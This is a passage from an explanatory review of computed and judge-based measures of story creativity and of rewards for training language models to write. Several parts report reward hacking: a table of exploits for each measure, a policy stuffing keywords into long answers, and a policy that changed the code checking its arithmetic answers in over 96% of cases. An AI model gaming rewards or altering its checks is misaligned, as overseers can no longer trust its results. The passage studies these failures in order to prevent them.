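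Embedding diversity is the average semantic distance between the vectors for a text's sentences:

embedding diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between sentences

If the three pairs in the passage have similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its diversity is 0.8. This score reflects that a sale, a dog and some money are different subjects, but not that the dog's behaviour follows from the sale. Reordering the sentences wouldn't change the score.

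Syntactic template scores ignore the words altogether. A program replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and looks for sequences that recur. Tutone and colleagues calculated three such scores, all of which are higher for more repetitive writing:

- the compression ratio, which is the size of the part-of-speech sequence divided by its size after a program like gzip has compressed it;
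- the template rate, the share of words that belong to at least one common pattern;
- templates per token, the average number of common patterns that each word belongs to.

Selling a shadow and selling a bicycle have identical parts of speech, so these scores can't tell the two stories apart.

### How the measures compare with readers' ratings

Tutone and colleagues compared these seven scores with readers' ratings of eleven qualities. Most of the Spearman correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index correlated at only 0.07 with creativity, and at no more than 0.11 with any other quality. With 200 stories, any correlation below about 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Even if noise in the readers' ratings limited a perfect measure's correlation to 0.7, correcting for that noise would raise the 0.07 to only 0.10.

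Perplexity correlated weakly and negatively with nearly every quality, most strongly with effectiveness (−0.23) and elaboration (−0.21). Embedding diversity was also negatively related to the ratings overall.

The highest correlation was 0.29, between the compression ratio and elaboration. Readers tended to find stories with more repetitive sentence structures more detailed. Tutone and colleagues suggest that descriptive writing often uses parallel structures, but length could also explain the result. A compression program finds more repetition in a longer text, and a longer story has more room for detail. Among the LLM stories, which had a length limit, the correlation was negligible, so the overall correlation came from the human stories.

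The study could have missed a real relationship if the researchers calculated the scores from the English text. A rare English phrase could then raise the Creativity Index without affecting someone who read the Italian translation.

Spearman's rho also detects only consistent rises or falls. Tutone and colleagues expect the best stories to have middling embedding diversity, since a very low value means a story repeats itself and a very high one means its sentences are unrelated. If they are right, the measure could be informative and still have a correlation near zero. The study reports no test for a peak in the middle.

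Whether a measure tracks creativity also depends on what it compares a text with. In the cue-word study, experts' ratings did rise with semantic diversity, but that measure compared each story with other people's stories written from the same cue words. Embedding diversity compares sentences within one story, so it can't show whether other writers had the same idea.

### Film plots, household objects and research papers

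A measure that can't rank ordinary stories might still separate clearly creative work from clearly uncreative work. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested three computed measures and an LLM judge on this easier task, with three sets of texts:

- 150 film plots by people, labelled creative, and 150 by language models, labelled uncreative;
- 573 unconventional solutions to practical problems, such as using an object for something it wasn't designed for, and conventional solutions that language models wrote;
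- the introductions to 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, matched for reviewers' scores on soundness and presentation.

The labels are crude, because a person can write a dull plot and a conference can reject an original paper. The researchers checked the plot labels on 100 pairs, and annotators found the human plot more creative in 88 of them.

The table gives the average for the supposedly creative texts first. The arrows show whether higher or lower values should mean more creativity. The Creativity Index here is an average over sequence lengths from 5 to 7, so its maximum is 1.

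| Measure | Plots | Solutions | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index ↑ | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity ↑ | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Compression ratio ↓ | 5.47 / 6.03 | 6.16 / 6.15 | 5.68 / 5.66 |
| Texts with a common template ↓ | 77% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 55% / 63% |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 for plots and solutions ↑ | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

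The Creativity Index separated "creative" plots from "uncreative" ones well, but it may have detected LLM prose rather than creativity, because people wrote all of the creative plots and language models wrote all of the uncreative ones. The scores within each group have a standard deviation of only 0.06, so if they are roughly normal, a human plot would score higher than an LLM plot about 99% of the time. Its scores did not differ between accepted and rejected papers, which were not divided into human and LLM authorship. Detecting LLM prose would also explain why the index failed in Tutone and colleagues' study, where readers considered human and LLM stories about equally creative.

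The gap also depends on sequence length and the reference collection. Human plots led by 0.22 with sequences of exactly five words, but by 0.09 with lengths from 5 to 11, because most sequences of 11 words are new even in dull prose. With lengths from 5 to 7, a second reference collection raised the human plots' score from 0.72 to 0.82 but reduced their lead from 0.19 to 0.11.

Template scores detected a real pattern in the LLM plots, which often introduced a twist with a version of "her life takes a turn when she meets". But the unconventional solutions contained more of the common templates than the conventional ones did, since even a clever use for an ordinary object reads like a set of instructions.

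Lu and colleagues also compared retellings of the same film plots from Wikipedia and two film-summary sites. The share of retellings with at least one common template was 70% for one source, 85% for another and 5% for the third. Since the films were the same, the measure must reflect how each site tells a story.

Measuring concepts instead of words didn't solve the problem. In a small test, Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted five core concepts from each text. The average distance in meaning between those concepts was 0.447 for human plots and 0.421 for LLM plots, identical for both kinds of solution, and slightly lower for accepted papers than for rejected ones.

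### The LLM judge in the same comparison

The judge in the table is Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a detailed rubric and step-by-step reasoning, the best judge that Lu and colleagues tried. It did better than the computed measures on solutions and, unlike the judges in the story studies, gave human plots higher scores on average than LLM plots. Given the averages and spread of its scores, a human plot would outscore an LLM plot about 76% of the time if the scores were roughly normally distributed.

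Yet when Lu and colleagues used the judge to sort plots into creative and uncreative, it was right only 51% of the time. They counted a plot as creative if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, and only three of the 300 plots passed, all three written by people. The judge was therefore much worse at applying a fixed standard than at ranking plots. GRPO needs only the order and spacing of the scores, so a strict judge could still be useful there, but it would be useless as a pass/fail test with a threshold of 4.

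The results for research papers were not encouraging. The judge's scores for a paper's contribution had a correlation of 0.16 with the reviewers' scores, and GPT-4o had the highest correlation of any model, at 0.23. Disagreement among reviewers lowers these figures, but the study doesn't report by how much.

The judge's verdicts were inconsistent, but the wording of the question may not be the reason. When the researchers asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional, about 20% of the verdicts contradicted each other. They attribute this to the wording, but in a separate test, the judge gave consistent answers across three identical requests for only 8 of 20 solutions. If those answers were yes or no, two identical requests would disagree about 40% of the time, so ordinary variation could account for all of the contradictions.

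### Measuring content instead of wording

*GENIE* (2026) describes a measure designed to respond to what happens in a story and ignore how it is worded. It gives separate novelty scores for six features: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes questions about a story prompt, about 17 on average, and assigns each one to a feature.
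2. A second model answers the questions for the story and for a population of other stories from the same prompt.
3. That model also rates how similar the story's answer to each question is to every answer from the population.
4. The program averages the differences for each question, and then the questions for each feature.

If q is a question and P is the number of stories in the population, the novelty for one question is:

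novelty(q) = sum of (1 − similarity of the two answers) / P

A question about the grandfather passage might be "What does the main character give up?" If characters in other stories give up a job or a house, the answer "his shadow" earns a high score. Rewriting the sentence as "In April, Grandpa found a buyer for his shadow" should not change the score, because the answer is the same.

To test this, the researchers took 100 LLM stories and had a model change one feature at a time. They also had it paraphrase each story without changing the content. Each effect size in the table is the average change in a score divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Embedding distance is the average distance between a whole story and the population.

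| What changed | GENIE | Embedding distance | Creativity Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Wording only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.29 |

Paraphrasing barely changed GENIE scores, but it raised the Creativity Index more than a new plot did. The paper also counts embedding distance as resistant to paraphrase, because paraphrasing moved its scores by only about 0.01. That is generous, since a new plot also moved them by about 0.01, with a smaller effect size than paraphrasing.

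GENIE does this with language models throughout, so it loses some of the simplicity that makes computed measures attractive. The model that compares answers agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66 against 0.59. It did less well on plot, at 0.55. Scoring is also slow, since answering the questions for one story takes about 34 seconds on two GPUs and comparing the answers with those of 50 other stories takes another 28. A group of eight stories scored one after another would take about eight minutes.

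A more serious gap is that nobody asked readers whether stories with high scores seemed more novel. The experiment shows that GENIE detects changes that a language model made to stories by other language models. Some of those changes were forced, such as retelling a story in the collective voice of some canned goods. *GENIE* deliberately leaves quality out of the score, so an awkward change can count as much as a good one. The researchers also had to use another model to remove incoherent stories before scoring, because nonsense can appear highly novel.

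### Novel solutions to the wrong problem

Novelty measures agree better with people when the question is narrow. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied AI agents that made repeated attempts at machine-learning competitions. Three annotators rated 300 attempts from 0 to 4 for how much each differed from the agent's earlier attempts at the same task, and they agreed fairly well (alpha = 0.72). The table shows how seven automatic measures correlated with the annotators' ratings.

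| Measure of novelty | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as a judge | 0.73 |
| Distance from the most similar earlier attempt | 0.64 |
| Distance from the average of earlier attempts | 0.59 |
| Distance of its concepts from earlier concepts | 0.54 |
| Share of concepts that are new | 0.51 |
| Average distance from all earlier attempts | 0.50 |
| Cost of adding it to a network of similar attempts | −0.33 |

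The last correlation is negative because an attempt costs more to add when it resembles many earlier ones. The distance from the most similar attempt is a simple calculation:

novelty = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier attempt

This works better than the average distance, probably because an attempt that copies one earlier solution is not new, even if it is very different from the others.

These correlations are much higher than those for stories, but the annotators had an easier task. They judged only whether the method had changed, not whether the change was a good idea, and they used the same rubric as GPT-5. The competitions measured usefulness separately, as performance. From one attempt to the next, changes in the GPT-5 agent's novelty were almost uncorrelated with changes in its performance (−0.02).

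Bhushan and colleagues also measured novelty against human solutions. For each solution, a program found the most similar of the competition's public solutions, which numbered 877 to 3,747, and GPT-5 rated how much it differed from them on a scale of 0 to 4. Gold-medal solutions by people averaged 0.74 and the GPT-5 agent's solutions averaged 1.42, although only about 21% of the agent's runs performed well enough for any medal. The highest average, 2.39, came from solutions that agents had written for a different competition.

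The researchers included these mismatched solutions as an upper limit, to show that the agents' solutions weren't novel merely because they were irrelevant. But using the novelty score as a reward would favour an agent that ignored its task. Bhushan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for novelty relative to their own earlier attempts, combined with a measure of usefulness, but they haven't tested this. In a competition, an answer to the wrong problem would get a low usefulness score, but code has no equivalent way to check a story.

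### A bad target can be a good limit

A policy trained to maximise any of these measures could do so with bad writing. The next table gives a possible exploit for each.

| Measure | Writing that would raise the score |
|---|---|
| Creativity Index | Random words, or a familiar story in new wording |
| Perplexity | Random words or spelling mistakes |
| EAD | A list of words with no repeats |
| Embedding diversity | Sentences from unrelated books |
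| Low template repetition | Scrambled grammar |
| GENIE | An arbitrary narrator, setting and plot |
| Distance from earlier attempts | An answer to a different problem |

A string of random words would score well on the first three measures and probably on the next two, so adding the measures together would do little to prevent nonsense from getting a high score.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* collected 8,618 judgements from expert writers who closely read human and LLM texts. In text from open-source models, expressions with greater n-gram novelty tended to make less practical sense in context. Human text didn't show this pattern, so people can apparently write unusual phrases that still fit. The study didn't train models for novelty, but rewarding n-gram novelty would push a policy toward rarer phrases that make less sense in context.

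Using the same measure as a limit removes the incentive to go further. Suppose that u is the share of a story's words that don't occur in a matching web sequence. A developer could add u to the reward, or subtract points only when it is below a threshold t:

as a target: reward = quality + w × u

as a limit: reward = quality − w × max(0, t − u)

The following example uses w = 2 and t = 0.5, with invented quality scores from a judge that is too kind to nonsense.

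| Text | Quality | u | As a target | As a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Random words | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Copied story | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Random words score best if the measure is used as a target, but using it as a limit penalises the copied story and doesn't affect the other two texts.

The weak correlations with readers' ratings aren't evidence against using these measures as limits, because a limit only has to detect a particular fault, not rank competent stories. The Creativity Index can detect a copied page, which will match long sequences on the web, even if it can't predict what readers enjoy. The repetition penalty in POLARIS is such a limit, since a story with no duplicate lines gains nothing by varying its vocabulary further. Perplexity could serve a similar purpose. Lu and colleagues consider it useful for monitoring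 fluency, and a sudden rise during training could be a sign that the policy has started to write gibberish.

Limits on these measures still need to be set carefully. A Creativity Index threshold that suits one reference collection may be too strict or too lenient for another. The score for human film plots, for example, moved from 0.72 to 0.82 between collections. A strict limit on repetition would also penalize a poem for having a refrain.

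A measure's results also depend on which texts it compares. Tutone and colleagues looked for templates that recur within one story, so their version couldn't catch a policy that writes the same story for every prompt. Lu and colleagues found the repeated plot twist by looking for patterns shared across many texts.

A policy could easily avoid a limit on copied wording by paraphrasing, since rewording a story in the GENIE experiment raised its Creativity Index without changing its content. A limit based on GENIE's answers would be harder to avoid, because rewording a familiar plot doesn't make it less familiar. But it would be slower, and the policy could learn to write stories that the model answers questions about incorrectly.

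## Can human writing anchor a computed reward?

Human writing can provide a standard for rewards that doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but there is little evidence yet that such rewards make stories more creative. A developer can reward a policy for writing text that is closer to a published story. These rewards compare the policy's text with human texts more directly than POLARIS, which put human stories in its training groups but left the scoring to a judge. Small groups of readers have preferred the trained models' writing to that of the original models. However, a reward for resembling past writing can penalise originality, and a policy can match the measurable features of human prose and still write badly.

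### Judges that preferred the model's version

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) first tested whether LLM judges recognise expert writing. They removed one section from a scientific paper, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had a language model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. Each judge read the rest of the paper and chose between the original section and the model's, with the two shown in both orders.

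The judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote it and which one judged, so their preference for LLM prose isn't limited to stories. The problem got worse when the researchers had a language model write a rubric for each missing section. With these rubrics, the model's version scored higher than the expert's every time.

These rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, and a conclusion earned credit for mentioning them. A model that summarized the whole paper in the conclusion met more criteria than a researcher who had deliberately left most of it out. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied had a similar imbalance.

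Calling these verdicts wrong assumes that the expert's section was better, but no readers compared the same pairs. That assumption is reasonable for well-written papers, but a language model, Muse Spark 1.1, chose these papers by rating their writing.

### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Li and colleagues then tried to correct the judge before training on it. Their method, RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics), searches for criteria that favour the expert:

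1. A language model follows a set of instructions to write a rubric for each example.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the expert's text and a model's text.
3. Another model, the optimiser, reads the scores and the judge's reasons, then rewrites the instructions to increase the expert's lead.
4. After several rounds, the researchers keep the best instructions.

In the first test, the expert sections started 4.2 points behind those by Muse Spark 1.1. Within five rounds, they were 2.76 points ahead on papers the optimiser hadn't seen. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections. The new instructions gave the most weight to keeping within a section's purpose and treated leaving out details as a sign of good judgement.

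The optimiser succeeds by separating people's writing from a model's, so it could settle on any difference between them, even one that doesn't affect quality. The researchers instructed it to avoid "superficial tells" and checked the result on papers of different quality. Experts led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on well-written papers, 0.95 on average ones and 0.37 on poorly written ones. A rubric that detected only human authorship would not be expected to produce this order. But the only quality ratings the researchers describe also come from Muse Spark 1.1, so the check may show only that two LLM-based scores agree.

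The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B on the learned rubrics, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. For scientific papers, they learned three sets of rubrics and trained on the first two. On a scale where the expert's text gets 10, training on the first set raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on that set from 8.1 to 11.0 but lowered its score on the second set from 10.4 to 7.0.

Including the second set in training brought that score back to 10.4. On the third set, which the policy never trained on, its score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, the same as Claude Opus 5.5's.

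The story experiment is closer to creative work. The policy read about 2,500 words from the middle of a novel and wrote the next 300 or so. The researchers learned the rubrics from lesser-read novels by winners of the Nobel and Pulitzer prizes. Training raised the policy's rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best of the other models, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. The researchers changed the judge for the test, but they learned only one set of story rubrics and used it for both training and testing, so they can't show how much of the gain would remain under different criteria.

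A learned rubric also needs a capable judge. When Qwen3.5-27B applied the story rubrics, it scored a model's continuations 0.55 points higher than the novelists' on average. In a third experiment, on Wikipedia articles, training raised the policy's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, and the researchers suspect their training judge was too weak.

### Who made the blind comparisons

The researchers themselves compared texts from the trained policy and the original Qwen3.5-27B, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the trained policy 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on stories. They found that the original model followed a novel's style poorly and often used weak similes, such as air that hung over a table "like a warm cloth".

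The results are too lopsided to be plausibly explained by chance, but the choice of readers might have influenced them. The researchers knew what the training was supposed to change, so they may have recognised its effects without a label. They describe both comparisons as small and preliminary.

Both comparisons also left out a policy trained on ordinary rubrics, so the results don't show that learning the rubrics caused the improvement. They included neither the experts' own text nor a frontier model, so a rubric score close to the expert's is not evidence that readers would find the writing equally good.

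### Twelve measurements of style

Rubric training changed the policy's style in a way that its rubric score didn't reveal. The average sentence in its stories grew from 13.4 to 27.1 words, while the novelists' sentences averaged 17.1. To correct such changes, Li and colleagues added a reward that code computes from 12 features:

- the number of paragraphs;
- the average length of sentences and how much it varies;
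- the average length of words and the share of long words;
- two measures of varied vocabulary;
- the rates of commas, semicolons, dashes, and question and exclamation marks;
- the share of the text that is dialogue.

The code compares each feature with its value in the novelist's real continuation of the same scene:

z = |policy's value − novelist's value| / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the feature across human texts. The feature scores 1 if z is at most 1. Beyond that, the score falls in a straight line until it reaches a floor at z = 4:

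feature score = 1 − (1 − floor) × (z − 1) / 3

The final reward is the rubric score multiplied by the mean of the 12 feature scores.

Suppose σ is 4 words for sentence length and the floor is 0.2. If a policy's sentences average 27.1 words and the novelist's average 17.1, z is 2.5 and the feature score is 0.6. If the policy's average falls to 19.7 words, z is about 0.65 and the feature score rises to 1. This adds 0.4 to one score but only 0.033 to the mean of all 12. If the other 11 features already score 1, the reward rises by about 3%.

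This small incentive was enough to change the policy's sentences. The table shows some of the features and the overall scores.

| Measure | Novelists | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and code rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Variation in sentence length | 12.58 | 6.44 | 14.83 | 12.23 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
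| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Share of words that are distinct | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mean feature score | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The code reward corrected the largest distortions without lowering the rubric score. It had less effect on dashes, and the policy's vocabulary became slightly less varied than under the rubric reward alone. Averaging may explain why some features barely improved. With a floor of 0.2, the worst result on one feature lowers the mean by only 0.067, so a policy can do badly on that feature if this raises its score elsewhere.

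The novelists' score of 1.00 isn't a realistic target, because it comes from comparing each passage with itself. A passage by another person would also differ from the reference. If the features are normally distributed and the two passages are unrelated, about 48% of the second passage's features would miss full marks, and its mean score would be about 0.89 with the same floor, which is still higher than the policy's 0.71.

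Li and colleagues report no reader comparison between the policy trained on the rubric reward and the one trained on both rewards. The researchers' 19-to-1 preference concerns the original model. The judge gave the two policies' stories about the same rubric scores, even though one policy wrote much longer sentences. Readers might prefer the more natural sentences, or they might not notice the difference.

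### Checks taken from a reference answer

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLVRR, which uses code instead of a judge to score answers during training. Before training, a language model reads a good answer to each prompt and prepares the checks that the code applies to the policy's answers.

The content checks look for keywords. The model lists the key points that an answer should cover, then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference for each point. Code finds these keywords in the policy's answer, in order, and calculates:

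content score = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other keywords come in between. Suppose a reference story mentions a lighthouse, a storm, a brother and a letter. A story that mentions the storm first, then the lighthouse, the brother and the letter, has three keywords in the right order and scores 3/4, or 0.75. A rambling story that goes through all four in order three times has 12 keywords and scores 4/12, or 0.33.

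The researchers average this score over the key points. They use three references for each prompt and count the best match for each point, which allows for some variation in phrasing.

For style, the language model writes three to six Python functions. Each returns true or false for a test, such as whether the answer is about as long as the reference or has a similar number of paragraphs. The model also gives each function a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

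The researchers trained several models this way. The table shows the average results for Qwen2.5-3B on five instruction-following tests, including results for versions that lack one part of the method.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Imitating 10,000 reference answers | 26.7 |
| Imitating 100,000 reference answers | 30.5 |
| GRPO with an LLM judge and rubrics | 28.3 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 |
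| RLVRR | 31.1 |
| RLVRR without style checks | 28.3 |
| RLVRR without content checks | 18.1 |
| RLVRR with keywords chosen at random | 27.0 |
| RLVRR with a simple count of keywords found | 17.8 |

RLVRR also beat the reward model when used to train a larger Qwen model and a Llama model. It added 0.7% to the time per training step, compared with 8.3% for the reward model. Preparing the data for 10,000 prompts cost an estimated $21.

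The last row is a clear case of reward hacking. When the reward was the share of keywords found, the policy learned to write very long answers that included as many keywords as possible. Comparing the order of the keywords and penalising repetition removed this incentive. The result for random keywords is more surprising, because it suggests that much of the benefit came from any overlap with a good answer, and less from identifying its most important ideas.

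These results provide little evidence about human writing or creativity, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers, so the policy was learning to resemble another language model. GPT-4.1-mini also judged the answers in most of the tests, and the researchers collected no ratings from readers.

Keyword checks suit the test prompts better than they suit stories. One prompt is a question about whether Facebook changed its name, and a good answer has to mention Meta. A good story doesn't have to include any particular word. In the lighthouse example, a writer who moved the same events to a submarine would lose a match, and one who invented better events could get a content score of zero.

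Jiang and colleagues checked whether RLVRR made the policy's answers more alike. They sampled five answers to each prompt, and the wording overlapped about as much as in answers from a policy trained with a reward model. But the overlap measures only wording, and most people would answer a factual question in much the same way. It doesn't show whether the policy would write different stories from one prompt.

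### Plans for a novel's next chapter

A policy can also learn from a human text without having to use the same words. In the method from Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, the policy plans the next chapter of a real novel. It reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary so far, descriptions of the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. A second model, which doesn't change during training, then measures how predictable the real next chapter is with and without the plan:

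improvement = 100 × (perplexity without the plan − perplexity with the plan) / perplexity without the plan

The reward is 0 if the plan lowers the chapter's perplexity by less than 0.05%, 0.5 for a reduction of 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 for 1% to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. A plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.7, a 1.5% reduction, would earn 0.9. Giving a reward of 0.5 for a small reduction helps at the start of training, when useful plans are rare. Before training, the plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict on average.

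The policy, based on Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 22 books published in 2024 or later, which the model was unlikely to have memorised. It is never shown the real chapter, so it can't earn a reward by copying from it, and no judge rates its writing. These features make the reward harder to exploit, although a vague plan might still earn something. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a plan that says "the chapter is interesting" without predicting anything specific. It also describes a version of the reward that uses another chapter, chosen at random. This could help expose vague plans, because they should suit the random chapter about as well as the real one.

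To test the results, Gurung and Lapata recruited people with jobs in creative writing through Prolific. These readers compared chapters written from the trained policy's plans with chapters from three other versions of the model. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy's chapters, with 20 comparisons per row.

| Compared with | Overall | Creativity | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 76.5% | 81.2% | 52.9% |
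| Plans from the untrained model | 64.7% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| A model trained to imitate chapters | 90.0% | 84.2% | 89.5% |

The second row isolates the effect of the reward, but it is the weakest evidence. Its overall figure is consistent with 11 wins and 6 losses, excluding ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The effect was weaker with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, and readers found the chapters written from the untrained model's plans more creative.

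The researchers also tested the reward's improvement score directly against readers' preferences and found a Spearman correlation of 0.33 across 60 comparisons. The correlation is modest, but stronger than any Tutone and colleagues found between their computed measures and creativity. But readers answered different questions in the two studies, and this reward has the advantage of a real chapter to predict. It can't score a new story that has no human version.

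Predicting the real chapter didn't bring the policy close to the author's standard. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to a model's, so the researchers left the real chapter out of later comparisons.

### Comparing a policy with thousands of stories

A single reference can make one author's choices look like the only right ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, instead compare the policy's stories with a large collection, using a model called a discriminator that learns to tell the two apart. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 25,000 popular stories from r/WritingPrompts and then applied this reward:

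reward = judge's verdict × probability that the story is human

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compares each of the policy's stories with a human-written one. It outputs 1 if it prefers the policy's story and 0 otherwise, so its verdict acts as a gate. The discriminator supplies the probability and keeps learning as the policy changes.

For an ideal discriminator, the probability depends on how common a story's features are in each group:

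probability = share of human stories / (share of human stories + share of policy stories)

More than half of the stories from a policy trained only on the judge's verdict had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. If a discriminator used only tone, an ominous story from that policy would score 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50), or about 0.17. A story with a tone equally common in both groups would score 0.5. The policy therefore gets a lower reward for overusing a tone, even if that tone improves the judge's verdict. A judge that scores one story at a time can't make this correction.

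The combined reward raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, which was not used in training. The policy trained on the verdict alone won slightly more often, but its stories were less varied and about 30% of them were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other models. GPT-5.5 also labelled these features, and Damani and colleagues report no ratings from readers.

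GPT-5.5 usually preferred the human stories, unlike the judges in several earlier studies. This may be because the policy had only 8 billion parameters, while many of the earlier comparisons used much stronger writers.

Resemblance alone contributed little to quality. When the researchers removed the judge's verdict from the reward, the stories stayed close to the human ones in style, but their win rate barely rose. The discriminator mainly limited how far the policy could optimize for the judge's verdict.

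The choice of features mattered too. The discriminator read a language model's short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. A discriminator, like a judge, can therefore reward something irrelevant, in this case similarity in length.

Stronger evidence that resemblance can prevent reward hacking comes from an arithmetic task. The policy could earn the reward either by solving a problem or by changing the code that checked its answer. With the ordinary reward, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even when the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original model. Adding the discriminator reduced this to 1%. The policy started to cheat early in training, but soon stopped, apparently because the discriminator learned to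 recognise the altered code.

This worked even though about 10% of the example solutions also cheated. The discriminator needed examples in which cheating was rare, but they didn't have to be human work. These came from another language model, o4-mini. Its task is harder with stories, because an unusual story may be either a trick or a good new idea.

### Similar sentences, worse stories

The original Qwen3.5-27B scored closer to the novelists on 12 style features than the policy Li and colleagues trained on the rubric reward, with a mean feature score of 0.68 compared with 0.61. But the researchers preferred the trained policy's stories 19 to 1.

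The individual features explain how this can happen. The original model almost exactly matched the novelists' average word length and share of distinct words, but neither feature measures whether it understood the scene. A story can have the right number of commas and still contradict the previous page. If a developer used the feature score as the whole reward, training would not penalize the contradiction.

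Training a model to imitate human stories can produce a similar failure. Gurung and Lapata trained a model to reproduce real chapters, and it repeated itself so badly that they had to cut obvious loops from its output before showing it to readers. After imitation training, Damani and colleagues' model wrote stories that superficially resembled human ones but lost coherence and got stuck in loops. A model trained this way learns to continue good human text, but when it writes a whole story, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

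Li and colleagues multiply the feature score by a rubric score, which reduces this risk because a story with a rubric score of zero gets no reward, however good its punctuation. This doesn't protect against stories that the judge overrates. If a policy learns a trick that earns 9 out of 10 from the judge and also writes sentences of normal length, it still gets nearly the whole reward.

### A story with no close relatives

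A reward for resemblance is in tension with the novelty that most definitions of creativity require. Suppose a policy continues a novel with a single 300-word sentence that the rubric judge considers excellent. The scores for paragraph count, average sentence length and variation in sentence length might all fall to the floor. If the floor is 0.2 and the other nine features get full marks, the mean is 0.8. The single-sentence continuation would then need a rubric score 25% higher than a conventional continuation's to earn the same reward.

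An ideal discriminator is harsher because the formula gives a story zero probability of being human if it has a feature that no human story in the collection has, however highly the judge scores it. A real discriminator is less exact, but it can't tell a brilliant innovation from a model's quirk if neither appears in the human examples.

How much originality a reward discourages depends on what it compares. The 12 style features don't measure plot, so a strange story in ordinary sentences loses no reward. Rewarding keywords from a reference restricts the content directly. The chapter-prediction reward also favours the author's plot over a different one, but it can reward a surprising idea if the author had it too. In practice, the synopsis already includes the main events, so the policy mostly adds detail.

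How a reward should use resemblance to human writing also depends on the task. A continuation of a novel should match the novel's voice, so resemblance is part of the quality the reward should measure. A new story written from a short prompt has no author to match, so a developer could use resemblance as a limit rather than a target, checking that each feature falls within the range found in many human stories. That range would have to be wide enough to include unusual writers, but a wider range catches fewer faults.

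None of these experiments tested whether resemblance makes stories seem less original to readers. Gurung and Lapata asked readers about creativity, but they defined it as engaging characters, themes and imagery, with few clichés. A chapter can meet that definition without containing a new idea. Damani and colleagues measured how much the policy's stories varied in features such as genre, tone and pacing. This can show that a policy has stopped writing the same ominous story, but each story could still resemble one already on Reddit.
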